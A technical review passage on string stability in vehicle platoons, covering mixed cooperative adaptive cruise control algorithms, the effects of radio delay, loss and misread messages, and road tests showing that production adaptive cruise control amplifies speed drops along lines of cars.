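Limits on engines and brakes make the gain rule unreliable in every kind of chain. Suppose two cars travel at 30 metres per second, 50 metres apart. The first brakes at 8 metres per second squared and stops in 56 metres. The second can brake at only 4 and needs 112 metres, so it hits the first even if it reacts instantly and its gain is below one for all small disturbances. Trakas and colleagues avoid this by basing each gap on a deceleration that every car in the platoon can achieve. Makers can do that only if they agree on a figure or tell one another how hard their vehicles can brake.

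### Two radio-based algorithms in one platoon

Segata, Ghiro and Lo Cigno, in *On the Progressive Introduction of Heterogeneous CACC Capabilities*, simulated platoons that ran different algorithms, not just different settings. Some followers used the PATH algorithm, which keeps a fixed distance and receives data from the vehicle ahead and the platoon's leader. The others used Ploeg's algorithm, which keeps a time gap (here 0.5 seconds) and receives data only from the vehicle ahead.

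PATH and Ploeg controllers need a further rule to work together. A PATH car works out its position relative to the leader by assuming fixed distances between the cars, but a Ploeg car's distance changes with speed. Segata and colleagues therefore had each PATH car treat the nearest non-PATH car ahead as its leader. Rödönyi's *An Adaptive Spacing Policy Guaranteeing String Stability in Multi-Brand Ad Hoc Platoons* describes the same obstacle more generally. Controllers that follow a leader usually need to know exactly what spacing rules the vehicles ahead use. Rödönyi proposes an adaptive spacing rule to solve this.

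The simulated platoons had 4, 8 or 16 vehicles, and the leader's speed swung between 95 and 105 kilometres per hour every five seconds. Segata and colleagues tested every combination of algorithms for 4 vehicles, a selection of patterns for 8 and 16, and 200 random mixes for 16. They compared each car's smallest distance to the car ahead with the smallest distance at the same position in a platoon running only that car's algorithm.

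| Vehicles | Followers, from front to back | Largest loss of distance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | All combinations | 0.18 m |
| 8 | 3 PATH, then 4 Ploeg | 0.23 m |
| 8 | 3 Ploeg, then 4 PATH | 0.05 m |
| 16 | 7 PATH, then 8 Ploeg | 0.34 m |
| 16 | 7 Ploeg, then 8 PATH | 0.02 m |
| 16 | 200 random mixes | 0.41 m |

These losses are small compared with the roughly 16 metres that a Ploeg car keeps at this speed. In the platoons of four, every follower also had a lower peak acceleration than in a string of ordinary ACC cars with a time gap of 1.2 seconds.

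The loss does increase with the number of PATH cars in front, but a simple calculation suggests that this is because the Ploeg car loses the damping other Ploeg cars would have provided, rather than because of string instability. A car that follows Ploeg's rule exactly has a speed gain of 1/√(1 + h²ω²), which is 0.85 in this test. In an all-Ploeg platoon, the fourth follower therefore receives only 61 percent of the leader's swing. Behind three PATH cars, which copy the leader almost rigidly, it receives nearly all of it. The calculated difference in its smallest distance is 0.23 metres, the same as in the simulation. By this reasoning, the loss cannot exceed about 0.6 metres however many PATH cars are in front, provided they do not amplify the swing.

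Segata and colleagues also simulated a three-lane ring road on which 25, 50 or 75 percent of the cars drove in platoons and the rest used ACC. Mixed platoons increased the road's capacity, as uniform ones did, and did not set off stop-and-go waves. The ACC cars were set to drive very smoothly, which made such waves less likely.

The results are encouraging, but the conditions were favourable. Radio messages always arrived correctly, all vehicles had the same engine lag, and there were only two algorithms. Each PATH car knew which cars ahead ran another algorithm, although the standard messages cars broadcast about themselves may not carry this information. The leader's five-second swings were also much faster than those ACC cars tend to amplify. *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* recommends including slow, periodic speed changes in any assessment of string stability,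 and this experiment had none.

Segata and colleagues relied on simulation because they found no theory that could predict how the two algorithms would behave together. The product rule cannot predict this either, because a PATH car responds to two vehicles at once and the choice of leader changes with the mix.

### Making different vehicles respond alike

Another approach is to make different vehicles behave alike. Pandey, Basu Roy and Baldi (2025), in *Adaptive Control of Heterogeneous Platoons with Guaranteed Collision Avoidance*, consider vehicles whose engine lag and engine efficiency are unknown and unequal. Each vehicle compares its motion with that of a model vehicle and corrects its commands until the two agree. The model vehicles are identical and form a string-stable platoon, so the real platoon comes to behave like a string-stable platoon too.

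The danger is that vehicles collide before they have adapted. Earlier designs ruled out collisions only in the model platoon. Pandey and colleagues also limit how far a real vehicle can stray from its model at any time, and use that limit to calculate a standstill distance large enough to prevent collisions. Their method handles differences in hardware, but makers would still have to agree on the control rule, time gap and radio link that all the vehicles share.

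Li, Darbha and Zhou (2026), in *Robust Lateral String Stability and Error Attenuation for Heterogeneous Vehicle Platoons*, use a common steering rule in which each vehicle uses its own mass, tyre and speed data to cancel its known differences from the others, so that all vehicles respond to steering errors in the same way. Any differences the rule doesn't cancel, together with outside influences such as a banked road, act as a separate disturbance on each vehicle.

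Errors can accumulate along the line if each vehicle follows the path its predecessor actually drove, but not if every vehicle receives the planned path by radio. Li and colleagues also let each vehicle pass to the one behind it a correction learned from its own errors at each point on the road. When the same disturbance affects every vehicle, the errors shrink from one vehicle to the next. When the disturbances differ, one vehicle's correction only partly suits the next, and the differences limit how far the errors are guaranteed to shrink. The bound on the errors still holds for a platoon of any length.

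## What communication adds and what it assumes

A radio link lets a car respond to a decision that the car ahead has made but not yet carried out. In theory, this can remove amplification at any time gap above zero. The theory assumes that every message arrives instantly and means the same thing to both cars, and that both cars respond to a command in the same way. If one of these assumptions fails, the extra gap a car needs depends heavily on which one.

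### Why the intention is worth more than the motion

Suppose the car ahead commands a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, and its driveline has a lag of half a second. After a tenth of a second, it is slowing at only 0.36 metres per second squared. Its speed has dropped by 0.02 metres per second and the gap has shrunk by less than a millimetre, a change that radar can hardly distinguish from noise. After half a second, the speed is down by 0.37 metres per second and the gap by 7 centimetres. A message sent at the moment of the command gives the follower the full commanded deceleration before its sensors can detect any change.

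If the follower has the same driveline lag and passes the command straight to its own brakes, the two cars build up deceleration almost together. A message with the measured acceleration would be less useful, because that value would start at zero and rise over half a second, and the follower's own lag would add to the delay.

### The gain of Ploeg's controller

Ploeg's CACC controller uses the intended acceleration. Pandey and colleagues write it as

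h × (rate of change of u) = −u + k_p × e + k_d × (rate of change of e) + u_ahead

where u is the follower's own acceleration command, u_ahead the command it receives by radio, h the time gap and e the gap error, meaning the actual gap minus the target gap. The weights k_p and k_d set how strongly the car corrects the error.

In a steady oscillation at ω radians per second, taking a derivative again amounts to multiplying by jω. Four symbols then describe the system:

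- H = 1 + jωh is the time-gap term.
- K = k_p + jωk_d is the feedback rule.
- G converts a car's acceleration command into its position. With a driveline lag τ, G = 1 / ((jω)² × (1 + jωτ)).
- D is the radio link, equal to 1 if messages arrive instantly and intact.

The control rule becomes

H·u = K·e + D·u_ahead.

The car ahead is at position G_ahead·u_ahead and the follower at G_own·u. The target gap also grows with the follower's speed, which multiplies its position by H, so the gap error is

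e = G_ahead·u_ahead − H·G_own·u.

Putting this into the control rule and collecting the terms in u gives the ratio of successive commands:

u / u_ahead = (D + K·G_ahead) / (H·(1 + K·G_own)).

With a perfect link (D = 1) and identical cars (G_ahead = G_own), the factor 1 + K·G cancels and leaves 1/H. The magnitude of 1/H is 1/√(1 + h²ω²), which never exceeds one. The response to a brief jolt decays without changing sign, so peaks do not grow either. The result does not contain the feedback weights, because the radio signal alone accounts for the leader's manoeuvre and feedback only corrects the remaining error. The weights still affect individual stability, which requires k_d to be larger than τ × k_p.

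Without radio, a car that responds late needs a time gap of more than twice its lag. The ideal link removes that limit, but it doesn't make the fixed-distance rule workable. When h is zero, the ratio is exactly one, so each car copies its predecessor in full, and any delay in the link pushes the ratio above one.

### Late and missing messages

A link that delivers every message θ seconds late has D = e^(−jωθ). The brackets then no longer cancel, and the follower amplifies oscillations at intermediate frequencies unless the time gap is long enough to compensate. The table applies the formula to the settings Segata and colleagues used in their simulations: k_p = 0.2, k_d = 0.7 and a driveline lag of 0.5 seconds in every car.

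| What the follower knows about the acceleration of the car ahead | Time gap needed for string stability |
|---|---|
| Intended, with no delay | Any above zero |
| Intended, 0.02 s late | 0.27 s |
| Intended, 0.1 s late | 0.61 s |
| Intended, 0.2 s late | 0.87 s |
| Measured, with no delay | 1.37 s |
| Estimated from radar with 0.5 s of smoothing | 1.98 s |
| Nothing | 3.16 s |

With these weights, an intention that arrives a fifth of a second late is more useful than a measurement that arrives immediately. Better tuning would narrow the difference. *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Constant Distance Gaps for Retrofitted Legacy Vehicles* (Massow, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) surveys such limits and reports that a follower that gives full weight to its predecessor's measured acceleration needs a time gap equal to the longest lag in the platoon, half of what it needs without radio.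 One result in the survey adds the link delay to this figure, so a lag of 0.5 seconds and a delay of 0.1 seconds require a gap of 0.6 seconds.

Lost messages act at first like a longer delay, because the follower keeps using the last message it received. At 25 messages per second, a common rate in CACC research, each consecutive lost message makes the newest data 0.04 seconds older. With the settings above, a time gap of half a second tolerates a constant delay of just under 0.07 seconds. A single lost message is therefore harmless, but a link that keeps losing two or three in a row exceeds that limit.

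If the link fails completely, D is zero. A follower that keeps a time gap of half a second then amplifies swings by up to 35 percent, most strongly at a period of about 14 seconds. Over ten cars, the swings grow by a factor of about 20. To prevent this, h² × k_p must be at least 2, which gives the 3.16 seconds in the last row. At 25 metres per second, going from 0.5 to 3.16 seconds adds 66 metres to the gap. A follower driving 2 metres per second slower than the car ahead takes 33 seconds to open that distance. If the whole line loses its radio, the cars further back have to open their own gaps in addition to those in front of them.

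A car could reduce the problem by changing its weights when it changes its gap. The 3.16-second figure is so high because the weights were chosen for a car with a radio signal. The ordinary ACC in Segata and colleagues' simulations is string stable at 1.2 seconds.

The follower can also soften the transition by estimating the missing acceleration from changes in the speed of the car ahead, which its radar measures. The raw estimate is noisy, so the follower has to smooth it, which adds lag. With half a second of smoothing, the required gap is about 2 seconds. Perfect, instant estimation would reduce the gap only to the 1.37 seconds required with measured acceleration, because sensors cannot measure intended acceleration.

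### Widening the gap as the network gets worse

*Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Variable Time Headway for Graceful Degradation* (Böhm, Schöneberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that adjusts the gap continuously instead of switching between two modes. A car that reacts only to its predecessor cannot settle at a time gap shorter than the time it takes to adapt to a change of speed ahead. To drive closer, it has to follow something further ahead, so the controller constructs a virtual car from the motion of two real ones.

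For example, if identical cars need 1 second to adapt and messages arrive 0.1 seconds late, the total delay is 1.1 seconds. If each car keeps a gap of 0.6 seconds, the car two places ahead is 1.2 seconds away. The follower therefore tracks a point 1.1 seconds ahead, giving a weight of 5/6 to the speed of the car two places ahead and 1/6 to the speed of the car directly ahead. If the message delay rises to 0.3 seconds, the total delay becomes 1.3 seconds. This is longer than two 0.6-second gaps, so each gap has to grow to 0.65 seconds. If the connection fails, the follower falls back to its radar and a gap of 1 second.

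This transition is much gentler than going from 0.5 to 3.16 seconds. Böhm and colleagues give a method for proving that each car stays stable on its own while the delay varies, and they tested the design in simulation and on small-scale vehicles. To prevent collisions, they also require that the gap never fall below its standstill value while the leader is moving forward, rather than relying on string stability.

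Böhm and colleagues identify two weaknesses in the design. The follower controls its distance to the virtual car, so a large disturbance further ahead could change its distance to the real car in front in unexpected ways. The design also needs a rule for deciding when the network has deteriorated permanently, because a car that changed its gap with every fluctuation in delay would create disturbances of its own. Böhm and colleagues leave that rule to later work.

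### Wrong messages, misread messages and clocks

A follower that acts on a false message will drive at the wrong distance. If the received acceleration command is too high by a constant b while both cars are cruising, the follower's own command settles at zero only when the feedback cancels b, at a gap error of −b/k_p. With k_p = 0.2, a false 0.5 metres per second squared brings the follower 2.5 metres too close. At 25 metres per second and a time gap of half a second, that is a fifth of the 12.5-metre speed-dependent part of the gap. A forged value of 2 would take away 10 of those 12.5 metres. Weak feedback gives a smooth ride when the messages are accurate, but it also lets a false message cause a larger gap error.

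Misunderstandings can have a similar effect without any malice. One maker might send the acceleration that its controller asks for, and another the acceleration it expects after engine and brake limits. If a follower reads every command 20 percent too high, the formula gives an amplification of up to 9 percent at a time gap of half a second, with the strongest effect on swings that have a period of six to seven seconds. Reading every command 20 percent too low amplifies slow swings by up to 4 percent, and preventing that takes a time gap of 1.41 seconds. Makers that agree on a message format but not on what the acceleration value means can therefore lose much of the benefit of the link.

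Massow and colleagues guard against such errors by having the lead car send its measured speed and acceleration along with its intended acceleration. The follower gets early notice of a change from the intended acceleration, and can then check it against the measurements. In their tests, the extra data helped keep the lasting gap error at around 10 centimetres even though the follower misjudged the lead car's intended acceleration.

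They also compensate for the link delay. The follower takes the last acceleration it received, works out how fast it was changing, and projects it forward by a fixed time. Designs that instead read a message's age from its timestamp depend on the cars' clocks. If a clock error makes a message look 0.1 seconds younger than it is, that much delay goes uncorrected, and the required gap in the table rises to 0.61 seconds. For controllers that use transmitted positions, a clock error of 0.1 seconds at 25 metres per second also misplaces the other car by 2.5 metres.

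### Unlike drivelines

Ploeg's result assumes that all cars respond identically to a command. Pandey and colleagues treat this assumption as the main obstacle to using the result in a mixed platoon. Suppose a car with a lag of 0.5 seconds follows one with a lag of 0.1 seconds, with a perfect communication link, a time gap of half a second and all other settings as in the table. The following car, which responds more slowly, then amplifies speed swings at 0.7 radians per second by 18 percent. If the cars swap places, the faster-responding car reduces the same swings by 25 percent.

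The two effects do not build up along a line. Each car's G appears in the denominator of its own gain and in the numerator of the gain of the car behind it. When the gains are multiplied together, everything in between cancels, and after N followers the total is

(1 + K·G_leader) / (1 + K·G_last) × 1/H^N.

Only the first and last drivelines remain, and the factor 1/H^N shrinks with each added car. A line that alternates between quick and slow cars damps the swing by 11 percent over each pair. So differences in hardware can make an individual car amplify a small disturbance, but they can't make the disturbance keep growing along the line.

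This cancellation requires a perfect link and the same feedback rule and time gap in every car. If makers choose their own feedback weights, each gain has its own K and the terms no longer match. A delay in the link also prevents a match, because D is then no longer 1. With a shared control rule, makers can keep very different engines. Without one, the early message does not by itself guarantee a stable line.

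### Road tests in which one team equipped every car

Milanés and Shladover (2014), in *Modeling cooperative and autonomous adaptive cruise control dynamic responses using experimental data*, compared production ACC with CACC on the same four Infiniti M56 cars. They added a radio to each car and ran the tests on public roads with other traffic in the adjacent lanes. The lead car's speed varied between 25.5 and 29.5 metres per second in four cycles, each with stronger acceleration than the last, up to about 1 metre per second squared.

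With the factory ACC, each following car overshot the speed of the one ahead, and the overshoot grew from the second car to the third and again to the fourth. In the models that Milanés and Shladover fitted to the data, peak amplification was 1.3 from the first car to the second and 2.3 from the first to the third. The fourth car's motion was too unsteady for their simple model to fit accurately. They wrote that this ACC was more stable than some others on the market and that its designers had taken string stability seriously.

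The CACC cars followed the leader without overshooting, although they drove much closer together than the ACC cars. In preliminary runs with two cars, the time gap was 0.6 seconds with CACC and 1.1 seconds with ACC. The distance varied between 15 and 18 metres with CACC and between 30 and 35 metres with ACC. A longer gap normally helps stability, so the comparison favoured ACC, but the cars with the radio link were still clearly more stable.

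Milanés and Shladover then used their models to simulate longer lines. When the leader of five ACC cars slowed from 30 to 26 metres per second, the last car slowed to 20. They expected a tenth ACC car to stop. Ten CACC cars did not amplify the same speed changes, and seven CACC cars placed behind two ACC cars reduced the oscillation that reached them. The ACC car directly ahead of the seven also had a radio, so the simulation does not show how well CACC cars would do behind a car that sends no data.

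Other teams have found the same advantage, within limits. Ploeg's group tested six identical Toyota Prius cars and found that the radio link kept the string stable over a wider range of settings than the factory ACC did. *Cooperative adaptive cruise control* (2010) describes a two-car test in which some measurements showed string-stable behaviour and others string-unstable behaviour, so a radio link alone does not guarantee stability. Massow and colleagues list the shortest time gaps achieved in experiments: 0.7 seconds with identical cars and simple feedback, 0.25 seconds with identical cars that compensate for delay, and 0.3 seconds with unlike cars.

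In each of these experiments, one team chose the controller or at least knew how it worked. The Infiniti tests also used mild speed changes because other drivers were nearby.

### Less than three metres apart

Massow and colleagues used a much smaller gap of 2.95 metres, which did not grow with speed. They wanted to get more cars through a green light, which needs tight spacing at low speed but only short platoons. They fitted the controller to a diesel Mercedes-Benz and had it follow other Mercedes-Benz cars on a former airfield in Berlin. The follower stayed within about 20 centimetres of the target gap when accelerating behind a car with similar delays.

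A follower keeping a fixed distance has to accelerate harder than the car ahead to make up for the delay. Massow and colleagues measured how much larger the follower's peak command was than the leader's in four versions of the controller, one of which allowed a time gap of 0.05 seconds.

| Version of the controller | Growth behind a car with similar delays | Growth behind a car with different delays |
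|---|---|---|
| Fixed distance | 6.4% | 16% |
| Fixed distance, with delay compensation | 7.6% | 10% |
| Gap widens briefly during acceleration, with delay compensation | 5.1% | 12% |
| Time gap of 0.05 s | 3.1% | 15% |

Every version produced more growth behind the less similar car, and the versions ranked differently behind the two cars. Delay compensation gave the largest growth behind the first car and the smallest behind the second. A maker that tunes its controller behind its own cars might therefore choose a version that does worse behind another maker's.

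The difference between the two columns is only partly due to the hardware, because the second lead car also pulled away more sharply, with a command that briefly exceeded 3 metres per second squared. The test had only one follower, so it could not show how the growth develops along a line. Massow and colleagues estimate the longest workable platoon by assuming the same growth from each car to the next. If the leader starts at 2 metres per second squared and no car should exceed 3.3, the first column allows between 7 and 17 cars and the second only 4 to 6. The second estimate is probably too low, since the part of the growth due to unlike drivelines need not repeat at every car.

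Massow and colleagues also simulated a follower whose delay, lag and response to commands differed from what its controller assumed. With moderate mismatches, including a response up to 10 percent too strong or too weak, the largest gap error during acceleration rose from a few centimetres at most to between 0.5 and 1 metre, about a sixth to a third of the 2.95-metre gap.

### Following the leader as well

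A car can also use data from beyond its direct predecessor. The PATH controller combines the intended accelerations of the car ahead and the platoon's leader, and adds corrections for its speed relative to both. With the settings of Segata and colleagues, the leader and the car ahead get equal weight. For identical cars with a perfect link and no driveline lag, the ratio of one gap error to the error in front of it then works out as

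½ × (jω + 0.4) / (jω + 0.2).

Its size is one for extremely slow swings, 0.79 at 0.2 radians per second, and close to one half for fast swings. The errors therefore shrink even at a fixed distance.

But the cars then depend on more messages and more agreement. Massow and colleagues decided against using messages from the leader for three reasons. The cars would need a shared procedure to appoint a leader and establish their order. Messages from a distant car with others in between get lost more often. And a follower can use its camera to check the identity of the car directly ahead, for instance through a code in the rear lights, but it can't do this for a leader it can't see. A false message from the leader would also reach every follower at once.

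An intermediate option is for each car to use data from the next car or two ahead. Ge and Orosz (2014) propose using radio data from more than one preceding vehicle to improve string stability. *Controller synthesis for string stability of vehicle platoons* presents a method for designing controllers with string stability as a requirement from the start, for cars that receive data from one or two vehicles ahead.

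### Seeing two cars ahead without radio

A car's radar can detect the second car ahead because the waves can bounce under or around the first. *Multianticipation for string stable Adaptive Cruise Control and increased motorway capacity* (Donà, Mattas and colleagues, 2022) adds this measurement to ordinary ACC. The car computes the usual correction from its distance and speed relative to the first car ahead. It then computes another relative to the second car, with a target distance twice as long, and adds half of that correction to the usual one.

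In the average example, based on settings from tests of real cars, the time gap can fall from 1.75 seconds to about 1.05 seconds without raising the peak gain. Strengthening the feedback on only the car ahead also helped, but less. In this example, the advantage remained even when the second reading took twice as long as the first. Makers don't have to agree on a message, and there is no communication link that could be lost or forged.

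Watching two cars ahead makes a large difference only if many cars do it. Donà and colleagues ran 9,600 simulations of 14 followers with randomly chosen settings. About 60 percent of the followers had to do this to keep the last car's swing no larger than the leader's. Smaller shares still reduced crashes. The simulated cars had no emergency braking, so the crash counts are meaningful only in comparison with each other.

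At least one production car already also reacts to the vehicle ahead of the one it is following, according to *Experimental Investigation of the Multianticipation Mechanism in Commercial SAE Level 2 Automated Driving Vehicles* (Donà, Mattas and Ciuffo, 2022). This doubled the minimum time to collision, the time left before impact if both cars keep their speeds. String stability improved by only about 10 percent, apparently because the maker had designed the system for safety.

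Watching two cars ahead also makes a car's distance depend on how other makers set theirs. If the car ahead keeps a time gap of y seconds and the follower's target is t, the follower settles at a gap of about (4t − y)/3, where its two corrections balance. A follower set to 1.05 seconds would settle at 0.67 seconds behind a car that keeps 2.2 seconds, because the long gap ahead makes the second car seem too far away. Behind a car that keeps 0.8 seconds, it would settle at 1.13. A maker could prevent this by limiting how much the reading from the second car may shorten the gap. Donà and colleagues mention this option but leave it out to keep their model linear.

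## Tests of production cruise control on tracks and roads

Makers do not publish the weights and delays inside their adaptive cruise control (ACC), so researchers have had to measure how lines of cars behave. In most tests, cars set to follow closely amplified a drop in speed, typically by a factor of two to five over a line of up to ten cars. Longer gaps slowed this growth and sometimes stopped it. A test by Ford and Vanderbilt University found instead that cruise control damped a braking wave. Differences in test setup probably explain much of the disagreement.

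### Seven models from two makes

The seven-car line that turned a 6 mph drop in speed into a 25 mph one was the last step of a larger study. Gunter and colleagues had already tested seven 2018 models from two makes, one at a time, behind a lead car, recording more than 1,200 miles of driving. The lead car held steady speeds between 35 and 75 mph, alternated between two speeds for at least 30 seconds each, or cut its speed by 6 to 20 mph for five seconds. The team then fitted the standard ACC model, with a sensing delay, to each car at its shortest and longest gap settings.

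| Fitted value | Shortest setting | Longest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Time gap h | 0.54 to 1.13 s | 1.73 to 2.05 s |
| Weight on the gap error, k₁ | 0.029 to 0.071 | 0.012 to 0.053 |
| Weight on the speed difference, k₂ | 0.165 to 0.338 | 0.116 to 0.221 |
| Sensing delay | 0.28 to 0.99 s | 0.15 to 0.99 s |
| k₁h² + 2k₂h | 0.30 to 0.59 | 0.56 to 0.89 |

The last row shows a value calculated here from the fits. For string stability, it must be at least 2, and higher if there is a delay. It is far too low in all fourteen fits.

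The longest setting helped less than it could have, because all seven cars also reacted more gently at that setting, with a lower weight on the speed difference. If the full-size saloon used in the seven-car line had kept its close-following weights at its longest gap, its value in the last row would have been 1.61 instead of 0.74.

The fitted models probably understate the problem. In a simulation of the seven-car line, the last car slowed from 50 mph to just under 34 mph, but the real car dropped below 25 mph, the lowest speed at which its ACC works. The models were generally least accurate for sudden dips in speed, where the typical error in the gap reached 9.5 metres for one car. In the journal version, Gunter and colleagues add that a model with engine lag would give a different assessment of stability.

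The finding of amplification does not depend on the models, though. Benjamin Seibold, one of the lead researchers, said in Vanderbilt University's *Road test proves adaptive cruise control can add to traffic jam problem* that the follower slowed more than the leader in each test.

### Ten cars from seven brands

In October 2019 the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested a more varied line of ten rented cars at the ZalaZONE proving ground in Hungary. The cars came from seven brands and had petrol, hybrid or electric drive (Ciuffo, Mattas and colleagues, 2021, *Requiem on the positive effects of commercial adaptive cruise control*). On the first day they followed a robot car around a nearly flat circular platform 300 metres across. The robot car drove at 30 or 40 km/h, braked at 3 m/s² to a lower speed, then accelerated back at 1 m/s². The team had also planned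 to test at 60 km/h, but cornering forces made several cars switch off their ACC.

Ciuffo and colleagues compared the largest speed change in the last car of the line with that in the second car. With the shortest gaps, the median disturbance more than doubled from the second car to the last. It stayed about the same with medium gaps and fell to roughly half with the longest ones.

The Arizona cars were string unstable even at their longest setting, but the two results are compatible because the Hungarian cars left much longer time gaps. At 30 km/h, these gaps could exceed four seconds on the longest setting. The Hungarian figures include the distance the cars would keep at a standstill, and 6 metres of standstill distance adds 0.7 seconds at that speed. Even without that distance, the gaps were probably longer than the roughly two seconds fitted for the Arizona cars.

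The disturbances in Hungary were also brief. The robot car took about seven seconds to slow from 40 to 20 km/h and speed up again. According to the gain formula, even the Arizona saloon at its longest setting reduces a speed swing with a 12-second period to about a third of its size, but amplifies one with an 80-second period by about 16 percent.

The choice of stability measure also matters. Ciuffo and colleagues used the peak change in speed. *Driving Towards Stability and Efficiency* (2024) used the energy of the disturbance to reanalyse recordings from this platform and from a five-car test in Sweden, and concluded that the ACC cars were string unstable.

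### Slopes that disturb every car

On the second day in Hungary, the cars drove a course with bends and hills behind a leader that used ordinary cruise control to hold a constant speed. Nobody introduced a disturbance on purpose. In one run at 30 km/h with the shortest gaps, the first car slowed to 26 km/h where a downhill stretch turned uphill, and the last car slowed to almost 10 km/h.

The median disturbance grew along the line at every gap setting, including the longest. With the longest gaps, most of the growth occurred among the first few followers. Ciuffo and colleagues suggest that this was because the cars at the back met the disturbance at a different point on the slope. A test on flat ground would not show this effect, because the disturbance enters only through the leader, whereas a hill acts on every car.

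In several runs, the drivers or automatic emergency braking had to intervene. With the shortest gaps on the hilly course, the cars at the back were sometimes less than 1.5 seconds from hitting the car ahead, assuming both cars kept their speeds. The researchers riding in the cars were not confident that even expert drivers could have avoided a crash if the lead car had braked harder.

Short gaps also added less road capacity than they seemed to. On the flat platform, a short-gap line carried about 2,000 vehicles an hour at a steady speed, similar to human drivers. After a single 20 km/h drop in speed, the flow was 407 vehicles an hour lower while the cars accelerated than while they slowed. The loss was 106 with medium gaps and 4 with long ones. The short-gap line then carried about as much traffic as the medium-gap line. The long-gap lines were the most stable but carried the least traffic.

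### How late the cars respond

Ciuffo and colleagues estimated each car's response time by shifting the record of its acceleration in time against the record of the speed difference until the two matched best. They consider 1 to 1.5 seconds representative of commercial systems, regardless of speed. They discarded 152 of their 340 stretches of driving because the match was too poor.

*Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux, 2025) cites a range of 1.7 to 2.5 seconds from the Swedish test. The delays fitted in Arizona are all below one second. However, Gunter's team capped the fitted delay at one second, and three of the fourteen fits ended within 0.01 seconds of that cap, so the true delays in those cars may be longer.

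The figures also measure different things. The Arizona delay covers only the time before a reading reaches the controller, while the Hungarian response time runs until the car's acceleration changes, so it includes the time the engine and brakes take to respond. The Hungarian figure may also overstate how late the car reacts, because the controller responds partly to errors in the gap, which build up only after the speeds differ.

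A car's time gap must exceed twice its lag in carrying out commands. If the whole 1 to 1.5 seconds were such a lag, the gap would have to be more than 2 to 3 seconds. Most of that range is above 2.2 seconds, the top of the usual range of ACC settings. Korbmacher and colleagues attribute the slow responses to makers' preference for a smooth, comfortable ride.

### Mixed makes on public roads

*Platoon of SAE Level-2 Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (Knoop, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes a 465-kilometre drive through the Netherlands on 13 June 2018 by a line of seven cars from four makes. A Tesla led the line, and ACC was at its shortest gap setting. The authorities allowed the cars to stay in the left lane and slightly exceed the speed limit, but other drivers still cut in. In the Audi, which had the most complete record, ACC controlled the speed for 98 percent of the motorway driving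 time.

When the leader slowed from 100 to about 70 km/h, the last car slowed to about 40. The drop in speed doubled over six followers, growing by an average of 12 percent per car. On another occasion, the leader slowed from about 105 to 95 km/h, and two of the followers slowed to about 75.

The most dangerous moments came when the lead car slowed, sped up and slowed again. Cars at the back were still accelerating to catch up when those at the front braked. The rear cars' ACC did not always detect the braking in time, and drivers intervened to avoid a collision. Knoop and colleagues concluded that these systems were unsuitable for lines of more than three or four cars.

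Knoop and colleagues also used a standard formula to estimate fuel consumption from the speeds of the first and last cars. Over 54 minutes, it gave 15.2 litres for the first car and 41.2 for the last. Both figures are too high for modern cars, so only the comparison is useful. Even the ratio may be inflated, because the speed records were noisy and the formula squares the acceleration. About a quarter of the trip's data was missing, and the researchers judged stability mainly from plots of speed.

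Czech Technical University's *AA4CC team experimented with several commercial cars with adaptive cruise control systems* describes a December 2019 test in which volunteers' cars drove in a line along an airport taxiway. The lead car slowed from 60 to 50 km/h for about five seconds. Cars near the back slowed to as little as 30 km/h and then sped up to about 80 km/h.

The cars surged to 80 km/h partly because the drivers had set that as their cruising speed. This kept the ACC following the leader but left the cars free to overshoot. The set speed was also above the leader's in the Dutch test. A lower set speed would limit the surge, but it would not prevent the first drop in speed from growing.

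### Whether order or brand matters

The order of the cars made little difference. On the flat platform in Hungary, Ciuffo and colleagues tried four orders, and each time short gaps amplified the disturbance while long gaps mostly damped it. This fits the theory for cars that do not communicate by radio, in which the product of the cars' gains is the same in any order.

The evidence on brands is less clear. Ciuffo and colleagues argue that the flat-track results describe commercial ACC in general, because different cars occupied each position in the line. But their comparison of each car with the one ahead suggests large differences between cars. The Toyota RAV4 appeared to damp disturbances in every condition. The Mercedes-Benz GLE and the Mazda 3 appeared to cause the growth in disturbances on the hilly course when all cars kept long gaps. The researchers warn that the cars' positions in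 the line could account for this, and they call for more tests of the Toyota. Electric cars did no better than the others.

Gunter and colleagues avoided this problem by testing each car model separately behind the same leader. They then used the fitted mathematical models to simulate lines of identical cars. Both car models are string unstable, but at the shortest setting, lines of one mid-size SUV could not exceed four vehicles without a simulated collision or a speed too low for the ACC. Lines of a hybrid hatchback from the other make reached 15 without either.

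None of these tests suggests that mixing cars from different makers adds danger. The identical cars in Arizona amplified the drop by an average of 23 percent per car, compared with 12 percent in the mixed Dutch line, but the speeds and disturbances differed, so the difference does not show that mixing helps. No team tested a mixed line and uniform lines of each model in it under the same conditions, which would settle the question.

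Mixing gap settings did help in the Hungarian tests. A line of closely following cars needed 6 to 10 percent less energy at the wheels when one or two cars in the middle used their longest gap. Most of the saving came from those cars and the ones behind them. The disturbance still grew along the line, but by slightly less.

### Why Ford found a benefit

In June 2018, 36 cars drove around a closed test track in three lanes, with twelve cars in each. The test took place at Ford's Michigan Proving Ground (Vanderbilt University, *Vanderbilt, Ford team up to measure impacts of Adaptive Cruise Control*). The lead cars slowed from 60 to 40 mph. Ford (2018) reported that human drivers each braked harder than the driver ahead, and that adaptive cruise control (ACC) outperformed them in almost every braking situation. In one run with ACC, the last car slowed by only 5 mph. The results were similar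 when only a third of the cars used ACC.

| Test | Car at the front slowed by | Last car slowed by |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona, seven identical cars | 10 km/h | 40 km/h |
| Netherlands, four makes | 30 km/h | 60 km/h |
| Czech airport, volunteers' cars | 10 km/h | 30 km/h |
| Hungary, hilly course, shortest gaps | 4 km/h | almost 20 km/h |
| Ford, one selected run | 32 km/h | 8 km/h |

Ford's figure comes from one run, and the company did not publish the gap setting. The setting matters because the Hungarian results show that a line of cars can damp a dip in speed at one setting and amplify it at another. The leaders drove at 60 mph and Ford set the cruising speed to 62, so the cars could go only slightly faster than the leaders. Ford's tuning may also have been better than that of the cars in the other tests, but the published account doesn't give enough detail to check.

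Daniel Work of Vanderbilt, who took part in the Ford test, also helped lead the Arizona study. Ford Authority's *Ford Study Shows ‘Phantom’ Traffic Jams Could Be Helped By Adaptive Cruise* (2018) quotes him as saying that the benefit would not appear in every situation.

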